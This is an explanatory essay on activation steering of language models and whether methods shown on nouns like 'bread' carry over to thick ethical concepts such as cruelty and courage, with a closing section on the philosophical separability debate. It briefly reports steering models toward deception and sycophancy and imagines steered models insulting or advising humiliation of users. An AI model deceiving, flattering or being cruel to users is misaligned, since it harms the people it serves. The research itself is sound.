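# Can concept-steering methods validated on concrete nouns handle thick ethical concepts?

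## What does it mean to steer a concept, and what makes an ethical concept thick?

Concept steering, also called activation steering, changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it generates text. A researcher looks for a direction in those numbers that represents a concept, such as bread, and adds it to them during generation. If the direction represents the concept well, the model writes more about bread. The technique requires no retraining and no change to the user's prompt.

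Thick ethical concepts, such as cruel, honest and courageous, seem to both describe and evaluate a person or an act. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how the description and the evaluation are related. It is natural to want to steer these concepts too, since it matters much more whether a chatbot is honest than whether it talks about bread. However, much of the early evidence for steering comes from topics and ordinary nouns. Whether the methods carry over to thick concepts depends first on what it means to steer a concept.

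### Activations, layers and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It passes every token through a stack of layers. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses for most of its steering experiments, has 62 layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2-XL, the much smaller model that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), each activation has 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

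A list of 1,600 numbers fixes a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and moving the point in a given direction means raising or lowering each number by a set amount. Steering rests on the idea that concepts correspond to such directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls this the linear representation hypothesis and pairs it with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. If that is right, pushing an activation along one direction also moves it slightly along many others, so no steering vector is likely to affect only its target concept.

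Some of the evidence for directions dates from 2013, when researchers found that arithmetic on word vectors could capture analogies. For example, the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), there is now a large body of evidence for language models. It is still unclear precisely why steering works, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

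### Adding the vector

The operation itself is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the steering strength, and h' is the activation that the remaining layers receive. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so those layers process h' just as they would have processed h, and the effect disappears as soon as the researcher stops adding v.

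Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Partway through a sentence about the weather, a model's activation is h = (5, 1, 0), and the direction for bread is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. With α = 10, the new activation is h' = (5 + 6, 1 + 0, 0 + 8) = (11, 1, 8). We find the component of an activation along v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For h this gives 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, and for h' it gives 13. Steering has raised the bread component by 10 without changing anything at right angles to v, such as the second number.

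The same α can mean different steering strengths in different papers. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps each vector's original length, which varies by concept, so the same α produces a larger push for some concepts than for others. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) first scales each vector to length one, then sets its strength relative to the model's own activations, so that α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation and α = 4 adds one four times as long. In the toy example, the push has length 10 and the original activation has length about 5.1, so α would be roughly 2 on that scale.

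Steering works only within a range of strengths, since too weak a push has no visible effect and too strong a push makes the text incoherent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added concept vectors to Anthropic's Claude models at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and asked the models whether they noticed anything. At high strengths, the concept took over the reply. One model steered with a vector for vegetables answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and stronger pushes often produced garbled text.

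The researcher must also choose a layer. Lindsey had most success about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used layer 37 of 62, whereas Turner and colleagues found that a vector for weddings worked best in GPT-2-XL as early as layer 6. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out about steering in general, the same vector can affect the output differently depending on the activation it is added to and what the later layers compute from the sum.

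Turner and colleagues trace steering by addition to image generators of 2016, in which researchers produced smiling faces by shifting activations along a "smile" direction. In 2020 the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to shift a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute, and in 2022 another group searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which had to be repeated for every vector. In 2023 Turner and colleagues showed with GPT-2-XL that subtracting one activation from another gives a steering vector without a search. Although GPT-2-XL is long out of date, papers from late 2026 still add steering vectors in the same way.

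### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to make a concept vector starts with a single word. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply began, and did the same for 100 baseline words, including desks, pasta, justice and courage. The average over those 100 words captures what the model computes when asked about anything, so subtracting it from the activation for bread leaves what is specific to bread. In the three-number example, if the activation for bread is (7, 1, 5) and the average is (4, 1, 1), the difference is (3, 0, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) used above. *Steering Awareness* instead averages over 152 neutral words, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* uses 99 words and a plainer prompt, "Here is a word:".

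Lindsey warns that a vector of this kind may carry meanings besides the intended one, and that its negative has no obvious meaning, since an average of 100 assorted words is not the opposite of anything. This matters much more for ethical words than for bread, because people may assume that subtracting a cruelty vector adds kindness, which the method does not guarantee.

The usual method, difference of means, replaces the single word with two piles of examples. The researcher collects texts that exhibit the concept and texts that lack or oppose it, runs them all through the model, averages the activations within each pile and subtracts:

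v = (average activation on the positive examples) − (average activation on the negative examples)

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 examples on each side. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a direction for moral value from 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. Turner and colleagues used only one prompt on each side, subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". Adding the resulting vector changed GPT-2-XL's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

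Averaging removes random variation within each set of examples but keeps every systematic difference between the sets, including any the researcher didn't intend. The choice of contrast therefore determines what the vector contains. For bread, the natural contrast is text that doesn't mention bread. For cruelty, there are several candidates, and they can produce different vectors that would all be labeled "cruelty". If the negative examples describe kind acts, the vector will include whatever separates bad acts from good ones in general, but if they describe thefts, much of that general badness should cancel out.

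The researcher can also get a vector by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the same two piles apart. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The list of weights is as long as the activation, so the researcher can use it directly as v. However, this vector was trained to recognise the concept, so steering with it does not necessarily produce the concept well.

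Sparse autoencoders begin with no concept at all. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few parts. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then reconstructs the activation as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and activity in the f's, and the second penalty keeps the number of active directions small. The resulting directions are called sparse autoencoder features. Templeton and colleagues trained such networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Because researchers name a feature after training, by reading the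 passages on which it is most active, the name is a guess about what the feature does. They can steer with the feature by using its direction as v. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines several features, choosing those whose average activity differs most between texts that show a behaviour and neutral texts. The stated reason is that a direction made from a few selected features should mix the behaviour with fewer unrelated attributes than a difference of means does.

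Researchers can also take a concept away. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction:

h' = h − (h · v)v

where v has length one and h · v is the multiply-and-add operation from the earlier example. For h = (5, 1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) that operation gave 3, so ablation subtracts 3 × v, or (1.8, 0, 2.4), and leaves (3.2, 1, −2.4). The bread component is now zero. Adding a vector tests whether a direction is enough to bring a behaviour about. Ablating it tests whether the model was relying on that direction in the first place. Cho and colleagues found that plain ablation of their moral direction did not work reliably, and so they subtracted the component twice over. In the toy case this "double ablation" gives (1.4, 1, −4.8), an activation of the same length as the original whose bread component has flipped from 3 to −3. That is a stronger intervention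 than removal, since it pushes the model towards the opposite end of the scale.

### Thick, thin and descriptive concepts

None of these recipes varies with the kind of concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* lists "bread", "justice" and "orchids" together as examples and treats all three in the same way, though philosophers would be less ready to group them.

Someone who calls a table *square* describes its shape, which can be measured. Someone who calls an act *bad* evaluates it but tells the listener almost nothing about what happened, which might have been a lie, a theft or a broken promise. Someone who calls an act *cruel* appears both to condemn it and to narrow down what happened. A theft from a large bank may be bad, for example, but it would have to involve some further suffering to be cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same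 point with *selfish*, since a bad act is selfish only if it involves giving oneself a certain priority over others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives a positive example, in which someone who calls Jane *courageous* praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk.

*Square* is a purely descriptive concept. *Good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong* are thin concepts, which evaluate with little description. *Cruel* is a thick concept, which both evaluates and describes. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), although R. M. Hare had drawn a similar line in 1952 between words that are primarily evaluative and words that are only secondarily evaluative.

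Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". They are action-guiding because the fact that one applies often gives someone a reason to do or avoid something, and they are guided by the world because whether they apply depends on how things are. For example, if a trainer's way of handling dogs is cruel, that is a reason to stop it, and the word "cruel" is correct because of what the trainer does and what the dogs go through. On Williams's account, *bad* is only action-guiding, while *square* is only guided by the world. A table's being square gives someone a reason to act only if they already want something, such as a table that fits a particular corner.

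Even this is controversial. Moral realists, who hold that there are objective facts about value, reply that *bad* is also guided by the world, since on their view an act is bad only if those facts make it so. The boundary between thick and descriptive concepts may also be blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that *honest* might be vague between the two, which is awkward because honesty is one of the first things people would want to steer a model towards. Defining a thick concept as one that *seems* both to describe and to evaluate leaves open whether the description can in principle be separated from the evaluation, and whether the evaluation belongs to the word's meaning or only to how people use it.

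### Mention, conduct and judgement

If a researcher claims to have steered a model towards bread, there is little doubt that the model should bring up bread. A vector might also lead it to count crackers and cake as bread, but that would look like a side effect. The model cannot treat its user in a bread-like way, because "bread" does not describe a way of treating someone.

Steering a model toward "more cruelty" can mean at least four things. The model may write about cruelty, be cruel, call more acts cruel, or approve of cruelty. If a user tells a chatbot that their brother forgot their birthday and asks what to say to him, a model steered to write about cruelty might reply with some paragraphs on cruelty within families. One steered to be cruel might jeer at the user for having a brother who does not care. One steered to call more acts cruel might say that forgetting the birthday was cruel,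 and one steered to approve of cruelty might suggest humiliating the brother in front of his friends and add that there would be nothing wrong with it. These effects can conflict, since calling a forgotten birthday cruel makes the model stricter about cruelty, while recommending the humiliation makes it more lenient.

*Mention* is what the model talks about. It is the easiest of these things to measure, and much steering research measures it. Turner and colleagues counted wedding-related words, and at the best layer their vector raised the share of completions containing them from about 2% to over 90%. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods across hundreds of concepts, uses a second language model to score each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept. It also scores fluency and relevance to the instruction. Mention covers nearly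 everything one could want to know about steering toward bread, but not about steering toward cruelty, because an essay against bullfighting and a story narrated by a gleeful bully could both earn full marks.

*Conduct* is how the model acts toward the user, such as whether it insults, deceives, flatters or helps them. A model can discuss lying at length without telling a lie, and it can deceive someone without mentioning lying. When Templeton and colleagues found features for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. To test conduct, a researcher has to look at what a reply does to the user. A cruel character in a story the user requested does not count as cruel conduct toward the user.

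*Judgement* is which cases the model classes under the concept. Philosophers call the set of things to which a concept correctly applies its extension, and a test of judgement measures where the model draws the boundary of that set and whether steering moves it. Cho and colleagues offer a template, though for a thin concept. They had models rate sentences such as "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" from −10 for morally wrong to +10 for morally virtuous, and compared the ratings with those of human participants. An equivalent test for a thick concept would have the model say which of a range of acts are cruel, first without the vector and then with it added.

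Changes in approval are harder to interpret. Researchers can measure approval by asking a model what it would endorse. Bigelow and colleagues did this for psychopathy and other personas, using sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", and measured how far steering shifted the answers. But suppose a model steered with a cruelty vector begins to endorse humiliating people. It may still class humiliation as cruel but no longer treat that as a reason not to humiliate people, or it may have stopped classing humiliation as cruel. The endorsement score would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing whether the model judges the same acts to be cruel.

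## How well does steering work on concrete nouns, and is it harder for abstract concepts?

Research on steering has only partly moved from concrete nouns such as "bread" to abstract concepts such as honesty. Turner and colleagues' early vectors included one for love minus hate, and the word lists in later experiments included "bread" alongside "peace" and "secrecy". So if steering fails for honesty, the concept's abstractness is not necessarily the likely reason. Researchers have also counted quite different things as success, so it is hard to say how well steering works even for bread.

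### A bridge and a benchmark

The best-known demonstration of steering used a physical object. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and clamped it, holding its activity at a high value whatever the text. Claude's replies then focused on the bridge (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregate and conquer*), so the effect was obvious without a scoring scheme. Most later work adds a fixed vector instead of clamping a feature.

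The Golden Gate Bridge is an even easier target than bread, because the concept covers only one thing and steering cannot change what it covers.

However, a model that talks about a bridge when someone asks for a pasta recipe is not much use. AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, penalises this. The overall score is the harmonic mean of its three marks out of 2, for concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f):

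score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so it is zero if any mark is zero. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the pasta gets c = 2, i = 0 and f = 2, so it scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33. If the reply gives some of the recipe and gets i = 1, the score rises to 1.5.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Steering did much worse than prompting on this test, which mostly rewards mentioning the concept. Out of a maximum score of 2, difference of means averaged 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. Prompting, which meant putting a written instruction about the concept before the user's request, averaged 0.894. LoRA, which trains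 a small number of extra parameters, averaged 0.615. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to about 1.07 on the larger one, but difference of means hardly changed.

The sparse autoencoder result may be too pessimistic. An automatic pipeline named the features, and Wu and colleagues describe it as skewed towards individual tokens and prone to miss high-level abstractions. Steering with a wrongly named feature will fail even if the feature works well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help select and name the features, and their scores came close to LoRA's. That is a large improvement, though LoRA was well behind prompting in the original tests.

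AxBench's concepts are descriptions of what sparse autoencoder features respond to, and many are oddly specific. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* gives the example "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" when explaining why it uses its own list of concepts. AxBench is therefore not a test of concrete nouns either. It is weak evidence about how well steering works on concepts like bread, and weaker still for concepts like cruelty.

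### Naming an injected word

Concept injection is closer to a test of nouns. Lindsey steered Claude models with a word's vector, told them to expect an injected "thought" on half of the trials, and asked whether they detected one and what it was. Another model graded the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name it correctly, without using the word before reporting the thought. One model steered with "amphitheaters" failed because it denied noticing anything, then compared its state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only afterwards remarked that this was odd.

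At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The 20% measures introspection, the ability to report on one's own internal states, rather than the success of steering, because a vector can change the text without the model reporting it. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model failed to report the injection, but the vector clearly succeeded in making it mention the ocean.

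Most of the 50 words in the main experiment name physical things, such as dust, trumpets and milk, but roughly a fifth do not, including sadness, secrecy, peace and memories. Lindsey also compared five categories of 50 words each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best on abstract nouns. Lindsey adds that the model seemed best at noticing abstract concepts with some emotional charge. The abstract nouns include "justice" and "tradition", the thin concepts "good" and "evil", several words that look thick, such as "courage", "loyalty" and "betrayal", and also "space" and "time". The comparison is between whole categories, so we cannot tell whether "courage" did better than "time". Still, the model's success with abstract nouns suggests that vectors can capture abstract concepts.

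Gemma 3 27B showed something closer to the opposite pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports how often the model detected each of 500 injected words over 100 trials per word. The average detection rate was 38%, but the model detected 55 of the words at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It detected garlic on every trial, and thunderstorms and scorpions were also among the easiest words. The words it never detected included irony, karma and skepticism, but also pillows, silk and mirrors, which are as concrete as garlic, though less distinctive.

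Prompts about concrete objects, science and computer code fell towards the noticed end of the direction that runs from the average vector for unnoticed words to the average vector for noticed ones. Prompts about abstract concepts fell towards the unnoticed end. The length of a vector had only a slight correlation with how often the model noticed it, and longer vectors did slightly worse, so weaker pushes from shorter vectors don't seem to explain the result for abstract words.

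Concreteness may well help Gemma detect an injection, but that doesn't mean concrete words steer better. When the irony vector was injected, Gemma's output denied that it detected anything, then included the remark that it felt like "a character in a philosophical joke". The vector had affected the text, even though the detection rate for irony was zero.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, distinguished more carefully between noticing an injection and naming the injected word. They repeated the experiment on two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 nouns that ranged from concrete to abstract. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent replies but named the right word in only 1% to 14%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's specific wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%.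 Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were on average more pleasant than the injected words and more concrete (4.06 versus 3.70 in human ratings from 1 to 5).

If the models could identify the injected concept, their mistakes should be near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it, and then guess. On this account, a correct name comes from the steering itself, which keeps making the injected word more likely as the model writes. Two other results fit this explanation. When the experimenters stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the injected word much less. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, the right word first appeared after about 43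 words, whereas wrong guesses such as "apple" appeared after about 12.

This makes it risky to compare concrete and abstract words by how often a model names them. If a model defaults to common, concrete nouns such as "apple", it will name them often even when their vectors are poor.

### Does injection just make models say yes?

A more basic objection is that the models do not detect the injected vectors. Adding a vector disturbs the model's output, which might make "yes" more likely in answer to any question. Lindsey tried to rule this out by injecting the same vectors while asking questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often.

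Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got a different result with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before conversion to probabilities. This gap can shift even when the answer stays the same. With a strong injection at the earliest layer, it moved towards yes by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked the unrelated questions. The two shifts were almost identical across all the layers and strengths, so the apparent detection was entirely a shift towards yes regardless of the question.

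The same model did well on a task where a bias towards answering yes would not help. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a vector on one of them and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when they injected the vector at early layers.

They describe one of their two datasets as concrete nouns, but they took it from Lindsey's lists, which include sadness and secrecy as well as objects like trumpets. Their other dataset covers abstract concepts such as betrayal and appreciation, and they built each of its vectors from 20 sentences that exemplify the concept and 20 that contrast with it. A comparison of the two datasets would therefore not separate the effect of the kind of concept from the effect of how the vector was made. This problem is common. It is easy to get a vector for bread from the word "bread", but researchers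 who want a vector for betrayal tend to write scenes of betrayal, which also contain many other concepts.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post, takes the objection further with tests of 14 open models on 50 nouns. Each test injected a concept vector and asked the model whether it detected a thought about a particular concept. Sometimes the question matched the vector, and sometimes it didn't, as when the masquerades vector was paired with a question about oceans. A model that could recognise the injected concept should have leaned towards "yes" much more when the two matched, but no model showed a statistically significant difference. The post suggests that injection makes models less certain in general, since it moves a confident "no" towards "yes" and often moves a confident "yes", for example to whether the Earth is round, towards "no".

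There is some evidence against a simple bias towards yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took pairs of words that Gemma was good at noticing and subtracted one word's vector from the other's, in both orders. In 23% of pairs, both results triggered detection. Since the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, they can't both be pushing the model along a single "yes" direction. This is a good argument against a simple yes bias, but a weaker one against the idea that injection reduces certainty, because a push in either direction might do that. Lederman and Mahowald found that at some layers Qwen said yes more often about its own injected thoughts than to any of their control questions, though in one of these settings it also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

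The dispute about introspection matters little for steering. On either account, the model names the word because the vector has made it more likely, or at least nobody has shown otherwise for these open models. Concept injection is therefore a demanding test of whether steering can make a model mention a concept, but it does not test the model's conduct or judgement.

### Traits, people and formats

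A few experiments compare different kinds of target directly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. They computed the steering vectors by difference of means, with 100 examples on each side, and added them at layer 15. For comparison, they prompted the same model to take on each role. GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the target, using a separate rubric for each behaviour.

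| Kind of target | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirates, vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The personality traits are psychology's Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism). Steering worked best on these traits, even though they are about as abstract as psychological concepts get, and worst on particular people. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition the model already has, such as how warm it sounds, but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie convincingly.

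Steering worked well for the Golden Gate Bridge but failed for Marie Curie, even though both are particular physical things. The Curie test required the model to speak as she would, while the bridge only had to come up in conversation. A model that mentioned Curie in every sentence might score well on AxBench's measure of concept and still impersonate her badly.

The high score for personality traits should be read with some caution. Across all 50 behaviours, steering cut the average score for relevance to the question to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. AxBench's harmonic mean would have made the overall score much lower as a result. Bas and Novak also acknowledge that the judge may score caricatures higher, so a model that gushes at everyone could score higher on agreeableness than a quietly considerate one.

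Their two analyses rank the categories differently. When they varied the steering strength, archetypes and matters of style peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures did badly in both analyses. The poor result for public figures looks fairly solid, at least for this model and layer, but the three-point lead over prompting on personality traits does not.

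*When is Your LLM Steerable?* seems to address the question directly, because its dataset, ASTEER, sorts 150 targets into three levels of abstraction. The paper tests three small open models at many steering strengths and uses another model to label each reply as under-steered, successful or over-steered. It excludes cases in which the model already showed the target without steering. With difference of means, success rates across the three models were 9–12% for low-level targets, 21–30% for middle-level targets and 20–27% for high-level targets. The least abstract targets were the hardest to steer toward by a wide margin, and probe vectors gave the same pattern.

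However, "abstraction" has an unusual meaning here. The low level consists of formatting and fixed phrases, such as using emojis, writing exactly three bullet points or opening with "Of course". The middle level includes sarcasm and a formal tone. The high level includes personas but also topics, such as "response mentions cooking or recipes", so bread would rank near the top. The result therefore concerns the difference between steering formats and steering meanings, not whether justice is harder to steer than bread.

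Formats may be hard to steer because steering adds the same vector at every step of the reply, whereas writing exactly three bullet points requires the model to stop after the third. Constantly pushing towards emojis likewise tends to produce either none or a very large number. Bas and Novak also found steering unreliable for formats. It worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting. If this explanation is right, steering suits qualities that can run through a whole reply, whether or not they are abstract. Warmth is such a quality, and perhaps cruelty is too. Courage may be less suitable because it shows only when there is something to fear.

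### When the recipe is at fault

A poor result can also reflect how researchers made the vector. Beaglehole and colleagues argue that some concepts need more than a difference of means. They train a classifier at every layer to recognise the concept, and the classifier can draw a curved boundary where an ordinary linear probe draws a flat one. They then work out which direction matters most to it. For each example they calculate the gradient g, a list of how much the classifier's output would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. The steering vector is the direction v, of length one, that makes the average of

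(g · v)²

as large as possible. In other words, it is the direction in which a small step changes the classifier's verdict most. They repeat this at each layer and add all the resulting vectors at once, so that the push does not depend on choosing a single good layer.

They report using this method to steer models towards human languages, programming languages, scientific subjects, Shakespearean English and the intended sense of an ambiguous word, and towards several concepts at once. Hardly any of these targets is a concrete object. They also report that earlier contrastive methods could not steer models towards some of these targets. So if difference of means fails for an ethical concept, one possible reason is that it is the wrong tool.

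Wu and colleagues also compared how well methods detect a concept with how well they steer a model towards it. They scored detection by the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one that lacks it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored 0.940 and difference of means 0.942. When used for steering, the same probes averaged only 0.098 out of 2, less than half the score for difference of means and about a ninth of the score for prompting. A direction that detects extraversion or cruelty well therefore may not make a model extraverted or cruel when added. A detector can succeed by picking up anything that usually accompanies the concept. If stories of cruelty usually mention pain, a direction for pain will identify them quite well, but adding it may only make the model write about pain, without any cruelty.

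### Abstract and thick are different things

On this evidence, abstractness is not the main obstacle to steering, so the fact that honesty is abstract is not enough reason to expect steering to fail for it. The only clear sign that abstractness matters comes from Gemma and concerns what the model detects, and the same comparison in Opus 4.1 gave the opposite result. Steering has worked less well for formats and impersonations of particular people than for tones and personality traits. However, none of the experiments isolates the effect of abstractness by varying it while keeping the recipe and scoring the same.

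Thickness might be a better reason than abstractness to expect steering to be harder. The two are easy to confuse because the usual examples of thick concepts, such as courage and cruelty, are abstract nouns. But *probability* is abstract without being thick, since calling something probable does not praise or condemn it. Some thick concepts also seem to be concrete, such as *coward* and *traitor*, which apply to people one can point at. Lederman and Mahowald included "coward" and "traitor" among the 821 nouns they injected, along with "mercy", "loyalty" and "dignity". So researchers have already steered with thick words, at least in the sense of adding their vectors. They scored these words the same way as "bread" and "pumpkin", by whether the model detected something and named the right word.

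A model steered with "traitor" can therefore pass even if it is no more likely to call a whistleblower a traitor. The trait scores in Bas and Novak go further because they measure how the model behaves, but a judge's score for a reply's agreeableness doesn't show which acts the model would classify as disagreeable. The scores also don't show whether a vector changes the trait it targets more than neighbouring traits.

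A test of whether thickness makes a difference would ideally compare concepts that are about equally abstract but differ in whether they are evaluative. For *courageous*, the obvious partner is something like *willing to face risk*, which leaves out the praise. If the vectors for these two concepts behaved differently, abstractness could not explain it. But many people who are willing to face risk are merely reckless, and adding conditions to exclude them, such as facing the risk for a good enough reason, seems to bring the evaluation back in. Philosophers disagree about whether any purely descriptive partner exists.

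## Can the description in a thick concept be separated from its evaluation?

The obvious descriptive partner for *courageous*, "willing to face risk", covers too many people. Suppose three neighbours run into the same burning house, one for a child, one for a hat, and one for the only copy of a dead friend's novel. All three willingly face the same risk. Most people would call the first courageous and the second foolish, and they might well disagree about the third. A better partner would have to include the first and exclude the second without relying on any view about what is worth a risk.

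Philosophers who accept separability think that *courageous* has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, which could in principle be separated even if English has no words for them. Those who accept inseparability think it is an evaluative concept without such parts. Much of the debate goes back to John McDowell's 1981 argument about whether someone could learn to use an evaluative word without understanding why anyone cares whether it applies.

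### The outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about facts. On that view, as McDowell understood it, a person who calls an act courageous detects some ordinary feature of the act and responds to it with admiration. If so, the ordinary feature must be there for anyone to find, including people who feel no admiration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the argument against this runs roughly as follows:

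1. If an evaluative concept splits into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description with the same extension, then someone could master that extension without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could do that.
3. So the concept does not split in this way.

Mastering the extension takes more than memorising past uses. The person must apply the word correctly in new cases and recognise their own mistakes.

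The encyclopedia illustrates the second premise with *lewd*. An outsider might be unable to grasp the sexual morality behind the word, even in imagination. By listening to a community that uses the word, this outsider would soon learn that it always concerns sexual display. But the community calls only some displays lewd. A swimsuit that nobody remarks on at the beach causes outrage in church. If someone put up a nude statue in the town square, the outsider could only guess whether people would call it lewd.

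McDowell does not require the outsider to share the community's values. *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) quotes a passage in which he says the trouble arises only for someone who doesn't try to make sense of them. An anthropologist can learn to use "chaste" without approving of chastity, but must at least "grasp imaginatively" what the word is for, as Bernard Williams puts it.

The burning house example works the same way. Suppose the outsider has watched a village applaud the neighbour who saved the child and laugh at the one who saved the hat. A third neighbour then comes out with the manuscript. Knowing how much the villagers care about novels and about dead friends would help the outsider predict their reaction, while more facts about the fire or the weight of the paper would not. But this knowledge only helps predict what the villagers will call courageous. They may be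 wrong, and as Elstein and Hurka point out, knowing which acts really are courageous depends on knowing what really is valuable.

R. M. Hare, one of McDowell's targets, thought the outsider could succeed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare held that we can mute the evaluation in a word such as "chaste" with scare quotes or a tone of voice, leaving a descriptive concept with the same extension. An outsider could pick up that concept by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. For example, the outsider might notice that the villagers applaud risks taken for human beings and laugh at risks taken for clothes. That pattern would hold until the villagers applauded someone for saving the parish archive. The only resemblance between the archive and the child may be that the villagers think both worth the danger.

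Scare quotes don't settle the question either, since nobody can put "courageous" in scare quotes without already understanding it. There may be another way to reach the same descriptive concept, as Hare could reply, but philosophers have mostly failed to find such descriptions.

### What the argument leaves standing

Even if McDowell is right about the outsider, his argument doesn't show that thick concepts are inseparable. It would rule out what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls descriptive equivalence, the claim that every thick concept has the same extension as some non-evaluative description that people could understand on its own. To get from there to inseparability, we would have to assume that separability implies descriptive equivalence, which the encyclopedia calls highly controversial (January 2025 version).

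A concept can have separable parts even if no single part determines what it applies to. *Prize-winning tomato* has two such parts, being a tomato and having won a prize, but someone who knew all about tomatoes and nothing about prizes could not predict which tomatoes it applied to. In the same way, *courageous* might consist of a description and an evaluation that together determine what it applies to.

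The argument does rule out a simpler kind of separability, which Hare and the earlier non-cognitivist C. L. Stevenson accepted. On their account, the description determines what a term applies to, and the evaluation only adds praise or blame. Elstein and Hurka think this is right for an ethnic slur such as "Kraut", which applies to Germans and adds contempt for them. An outsider who doesn't understand the contempt can still predict whom a bigot will call by that name. If *courageous* worked like this, the outsider in the village would have no difficulty with the manuscript.

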